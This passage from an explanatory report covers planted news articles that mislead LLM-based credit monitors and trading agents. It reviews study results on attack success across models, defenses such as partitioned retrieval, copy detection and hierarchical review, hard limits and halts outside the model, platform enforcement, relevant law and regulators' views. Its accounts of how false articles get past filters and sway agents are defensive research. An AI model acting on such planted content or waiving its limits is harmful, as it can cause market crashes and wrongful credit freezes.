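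Even with no planted articles, the combined defense changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% when the undefended system was run again. The defended system discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, though the test could have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

Each forecast also took 48 model calls. Checking five passages in each of the eight parts took 40, and making the forecasts took the other eight. A lender that updates 10,000 companies every morning would need 480,000 calls, compared with 10,000 for a single-forecast system.

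A system that searches the open web can't use this version of partitioning, because the operator must control the search index to assign every page to one part and keep each forecast's searches inside that part. On the open web, ten agents that ask similar questions can all find the same planted page. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the filter is the only defense they tested that open-web systems can use, and the altered articles often get past it.

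An operator could still divide the pages after the search engine returns them, as Lu and Zhang's system did. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this with teams of agents, where it would be harder because each agent chooses its next search based on what it has read. They suggest separating evidence by source instead, but nobody in these studies has tested that.

### Larger models, debate and review

A better model protected Wang and Saxena's trading agent against some kinds of false information but not others. The table shows how often each kind changed the agent's decision:

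| Type of false information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Shift in sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Made-up indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |

GPT-5 could compare the made-up indicators with the real ones just as GPT-4o could, but it did much worse, so a more capable model won't necessarily use its abilities. All three models are now old, but the newer models in Zhang and Stadie's tests also followed invented articles most of the time.

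Adding agents helped only in some arrangements. Having three analysts debate for two rounds before a trader read the discussion gave almost no protection. A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 28%. Hierarchical review, in which one agent combined separate reports on the company's finances, price indicators and market sentiment into a summary for the trader, reduced it to 9%.

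The false claim still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run. In the hierarchical version, the combined report presented it alongside evidence that didn't support it, so the trader received a cautious summary. In the debate version, the analysts persuaded one another to agree, although they had all read the same news. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise points out that agents sharing a model or a collection of documents provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

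Hierarchical review may be less useful than the 9% implies. Wang and Saxena report almost no false alarms, but they measured this on an ordinary day's news. They didn't test whether the team would act on a report of a genuine arrest, which the price indicators wouldn't support at first either, and a team that ignored all arrest reports, true or false, would get the same 9%.

### Five articles with one source

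Corroboration means support from sources that obtained a claim independently. Suppose a lender's monitor finds five articles that say Halden has lost its largest customer:

| Article | Where it got the claim |
|---|---|
| Fake trade newspaper | Invented it |
| Regional news site | Reprinted the fake newspaper's article |
| Business blog | Rewrote the regional site's version |
| Investor newsletter | Summarized the blog and the regional site as "several reports" |
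| News aggregator | Copied the newsletter |

All five reports trace back to the fake newspaper, so the lender has only one source. Suppose such a report is four times as likely to appear if Halden is about to default as if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds of default by 4, which raises a 3% estimate to 11%. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and raise the estimate to 97%. But once the first article exists, the other four could appear whether or not the claim is true, so the estimate should stay at 11%. A report based on a separate interview with the customer would count as a second source and raise the estimate to 33%.

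Copying of this kind is common in honest news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had near-copies from another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner or licensed sharing.

Language models often treat copies of a report as confirmation. In tests by Metales and colleagues, the small model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people when shown one report of each, and 90% when shown three identical reports from different outlets. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, showing a social media user's table twice was enough to overturn the models' preference for a government source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the preference.

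#### Finding the copies

A monitor can group articles that share a source and show the model only the earliest from each group. Comparing the articles' wording works for finding simple reprints. Metales and colleagues' software linked 92% of lightly edited copies to the original but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded.

They then compared names, dates, numbers and quotations, because a rewrite usually keeps these while an independent reporter finds new ones:

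novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

The software treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of the items were new. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of cases where journalists had reworked the same source, because they usually added details of their own.

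With both methods, phi4 accepted far fewer false claims when given one report per group. The rate started between 57% and 67% and fell to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, though another small model's fell by 10. Grouping can't help if two people agree to publish the same lie without copying each other, and it helps little if a model already accepts a claim from a single report.

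A simple rule requiring two separate sources worked badly in a simulation by Metales and colleagues. They gave each false claim ten copies besides the original. Their software had a 92% chance of recognizing each copy as a copy, and any copy it missed counted as a second source. The rule therefore let through 57% of the false claims (1 − 0.92¹⁰). It also blocked half of the true claims, because those had only one source.

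### What established outlets miss

Rules that favor established or repeated reports also delay true warnings. Suppose a newspaper near Halden's main depot reports on Monday that drivers haven't been paid, and the national trade press confirms it on Thursday. A lender that requires two sources, or accepts only large publishers, would learn of the problem three days late and might lend Halden more money in the meantime.

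Taking the median causes the same delay. If the local report raised one of seven forecasts to 90%, the median would still be about 20%, whether the report was true or false. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, partitioned retrieval reduced the response to a new, genuine article by about a third.

Lu and Zhang's allow-list excluded about 8,600 publishers, or four in five. It didn't reduce accuracy, but their questions came from forecasting sites, where people tend to ask about widely reported events. For a mid-sized haulage company, the local newspaper may be the only outlet with a reporter who knows the drivers. None of these studies measured how many warnings from such outlets a monitor would miss if it used an allow-list.

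Excluding local outlets could give planted articles more influence. If the lender's list removed two of the three genuine articles about Halden in a week, a false one that got through would make up half of the remaining coverage instead of a quarter. Lu and Zhang's stricter relevance filter had a similar effect. A lender could avoid this by telephoning Halden's customer when an unlisted outlet publishes a report, without letting the report change the estimate.

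## Limits on automatic action, platform enforcement and law

If a planted article gets past every check, the damage depends on what the operator lets the monitor do next. A false alert wastes a few minutes of a credit officer's time, but an automatic freeze on Halden's credit could leave the company unable to pay its drivers, which would start to make the invented report true.

An operator can limit the harm without knowing which articles are false. It can cap the size of an automatic action, delay the action or set it to expire, stop the system after a loss, or require a person to approve rare, large decisions. These rules need to run in ordinary software outside the language model, because an article that leads the model to sell could also lead it to make an exception.

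### Halts and loss limits

Wang and Saxena tested three controls in their simulation, in which one false headline crashed a stock. A fast halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes if, within one minute, the price fell by more than three standard deviations of its changes in a calm market. The halt could take effect before a model responded. Hard limits capped each agent at its original 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. A corroboration rule let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it.

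The table shows the average maximum fall in the price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last two columns involve heavy selling by someone else and no false news.

| Controls | False headline | Large outside sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
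| Corroboration rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The corroboration rule never failed against the headline because no second source had repeated it. When the team assumed the rule failed for half of the agents, for instance because another outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. With the halt and the hard limits also in place, the market never crashed. With the hard limits alone, it still crashed in 6% of headline runs because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

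A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than sell its shares. Many investors use stop-losses, which instruct a broker to sell their shares if the price drops as far as a limit they have chosen. When the simulated agents used stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales lowered the price and triggered more stop-losses.

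US exchanges have their own trading halt, called Limit Up-Limit Down, but it didn't trigger in any of 300 headline runs. In the simulated version, trading pauses if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% below its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. For example, if the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $96.80 and the limit to $91.96, so the 8% fall doesn't reach it. A sudden drop from $100 would reach the limit at about $95.

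None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without a model. Seven have published code, but none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. One release lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss described in its paper. These are research prototypes that can't place orders, so a developer who connects one to a brokerage account could still add limits.

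SEC Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. But an order to sell 300 shares that a customer already owns is unlikely to exceed a credit limit, so the US rule alone might not prevent the simulated crash. Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

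### The price of waiting

Halts also interrupt ordinary trading. In an hour without a shock, the fast halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The controls still kept the price within 1.5 percentage points of where it would have been without agents.

When Wang and Saxena simulated an 8% fall in the company's real value, investors as a group did better with the halt even though the bad news was true. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% to 11% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the halt and the hard limits, the price settled at almost exactly the new value. But an investor who sold before everyone else could have avoided much of the loss, so individual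 customers still have a reason to want a fast agent.

A lender faces a similar choice when it reads that Halden is insolvent. If a telephone call can settle the matter within a day, waiting is better than freezing credit immediately when

(1 − p) × H > p × D

where p is the probability that the report is true, H is the cost of a mistaken freeze and D is the extra loss from a day's delay if Halden really is insolvent. With H at $80,000 and D at $120,000, the lender should wait if p is below 40%. In the earlier example with 10,000 companies, 90% of insolvency reports were true when false ones were rare, so the lender should freeze credit immediately. When false reports became common, only 31% were true, and it should call first.

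The lender could also take a smaller step straight away, such as capping new borrowing for two days. This would cost Halden less if the report were false and would still limit the lender's loss if it were true.

Human approval is practical only if it is rare. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says in her speech *Agents of change* that involving a person in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring a second approval only for large or urgent orders.

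### What platforms remove

Google's spam policies prohibit cloaking, hidden text and mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings. After tightening its policies in March 2024, Google reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its search results. This is the company's own figure and covers such content in general, so it doesn't show how often planted claims still reach AI answers.

Google also reported in November 2024 that it had blocked more than 1,000 sites run by Glassbridge, the network of Chinese PR firms, from Google News features and its Discover feed. The pages stayed on the web, where other companies' crawlers could still collect them.

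AI companies mostly act against people who use their models to produce planted content. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, but the bans didn't take down the institute's website. Companies may also correct a false claim after it appears in an AI answer, as DuckDuckGo did with the rabies story. Fixing the whole category of such errors is harder, and neither Google nor OpenAI treated the Dark Sourcery findings as a security vulnerability.

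Press-release services can check who is submitting a release. GlobeNewswire blamed a fraudulent account for the fake Walmart partnership announcement it distributed in 2021, and said it had added authentication steps. Since September 2025, the SEC has required people filing on EDGAR, where the false offer for Avon appeared, to log in with individual credentials and multi-factor authentication. These checks should make impostors easier to stop or trace, but a real company can still file a false statement.

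Most enforcement reports count the accounts or sites a company has removed, which doesn't show how much influence the removals prevented. The effect of Community Notes, the corrections users can attach to posts on X, is easier to measure. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated that a note reduced later reposts by about 46%. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. An AI monitor that collects posts within minutes would also usually collect a post before its note appeared.

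### Which conduct is illegal

Neither the US nor the EU has a general ban on planting content for AI systems, but existing laws cover much of the harmful conduct.

#### Market manipulation

In the US, SEC Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The person making the statement must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true, so carelessness alone is not enough. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who should have known that the information they spread was false or misleading, whether or not they traded, which is how the French regulator could fine Bloomberg for the Vinci alerts. Neither rule requires a human to read the false statement, so a lie written only for trading agents would probably violate both.

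Leaving out facts is harder to judge. A half-truth can be illegal under Rule 10b-5, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the rule. An investor who accurately reports Halden's late payment and leaves out its new credit line may be within the law. If the investor also writes that Halden is running out of cash, leaving out the credit line could make that statement misleading.

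US law also requires people to disclose any payment they receive from a company for promoting its shares, even if everything they write is true. The SEC relied on this rule in its 2017 cases about investment articles. The rule could also apply to articles that GEO vendors place for US-listed companies before earnings announcements.

#### Foreign agents

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires disclosure, not accuracy. People who do political or publicity work in the US for a foreign government generally have to register, file copies of the material they distribute and label it. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison. However, in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a contractor who leaves out a label now has less reason to fear prosecution.

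The law has little effect on operators who stay in Russia, although US authorities can seize their domains. In September 2024, they seized 32 domains used in the Doppelgänger campaign, citing money laundering and trademark violations.

#### Fraud and hijacked accounts

The Dark Sourcery scammers commit wire fraud under US law if they use false phone numbers to get people's money. The maximum sentence is 20 years in most cases. A 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each fake product review.

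Hijacking an account is a crime whatever the attacker posts. In January 2024, hackers used the SEC's X account to announce falsely that it had approved funds holding bitcoin. The SEC approved them the next day, but a man who helped take over the account still received a 14-month prison sentence.

#### What remains lawful

Much one-sided content is legal. A registered agent of a foreign government can leave out facts that don't favor that government, as long as the agent includes the required disclosure. The Hanover Institute's reports may therefore be lawful even though the site looks like an independent think tank. The agent has to label the material, but a chatbot that cites it does not.

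The US Constitution also protects a good deal of false speech, especially about politics, when the speaker isn't trying to defraud or defame anyone. This probably covers the jokes on r/poisonai. A short seller can publish accurate bad news about Halden, and Halden can write clear pages for AI assistants to find.

### Regulators on AI trading agents

Wang and Saxena write that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. Breeden was more cautious in a June speech, saying that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warning that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility. A false headline could be such a trigger, though Breeden didn't mention planted news. Breeden suggested studying market-wide kill switches but didn't propose a rule requiring them.

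Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. In a letter dated April 1, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation and said the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate herding by trading agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, had asked for further work on agents in payments and markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (Bank of England, 2026).

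The Bank's tone became more urgent in the autumn. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported on September 30 that Governor Andrew Bailey wanted a kill switch before regulation arrived. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that committee member Jonathan Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026), published on November 26, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

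Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms' agents, not those that retail investors connect to their own accounts.

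On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other US House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about those retail agents. They asked whether it had required position limits or trade approvals, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information, prompt injections or social media rumors. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, since brokers' disclosures say they don't supervise or audit such agents. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

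The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. Committee Democrats also requested wider public comment on AI in finance, and Better Markets replied in August with its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026).

SEC chair Paul Atkins had already argued for a flexible approach in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), where he praised the SEC for letting electronic trading systems develop in the 1990s before it wrote a framework for them. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that Atkins sees no need for an entirely new set of rules for AI, though he recognizes that errors could now spread much faster.

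Brokers and advisers that use AI agents without meaningful human review face risks under existing rules, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). It is less clear what a broker owes a customer whose own agent sells everything because of a false headline.
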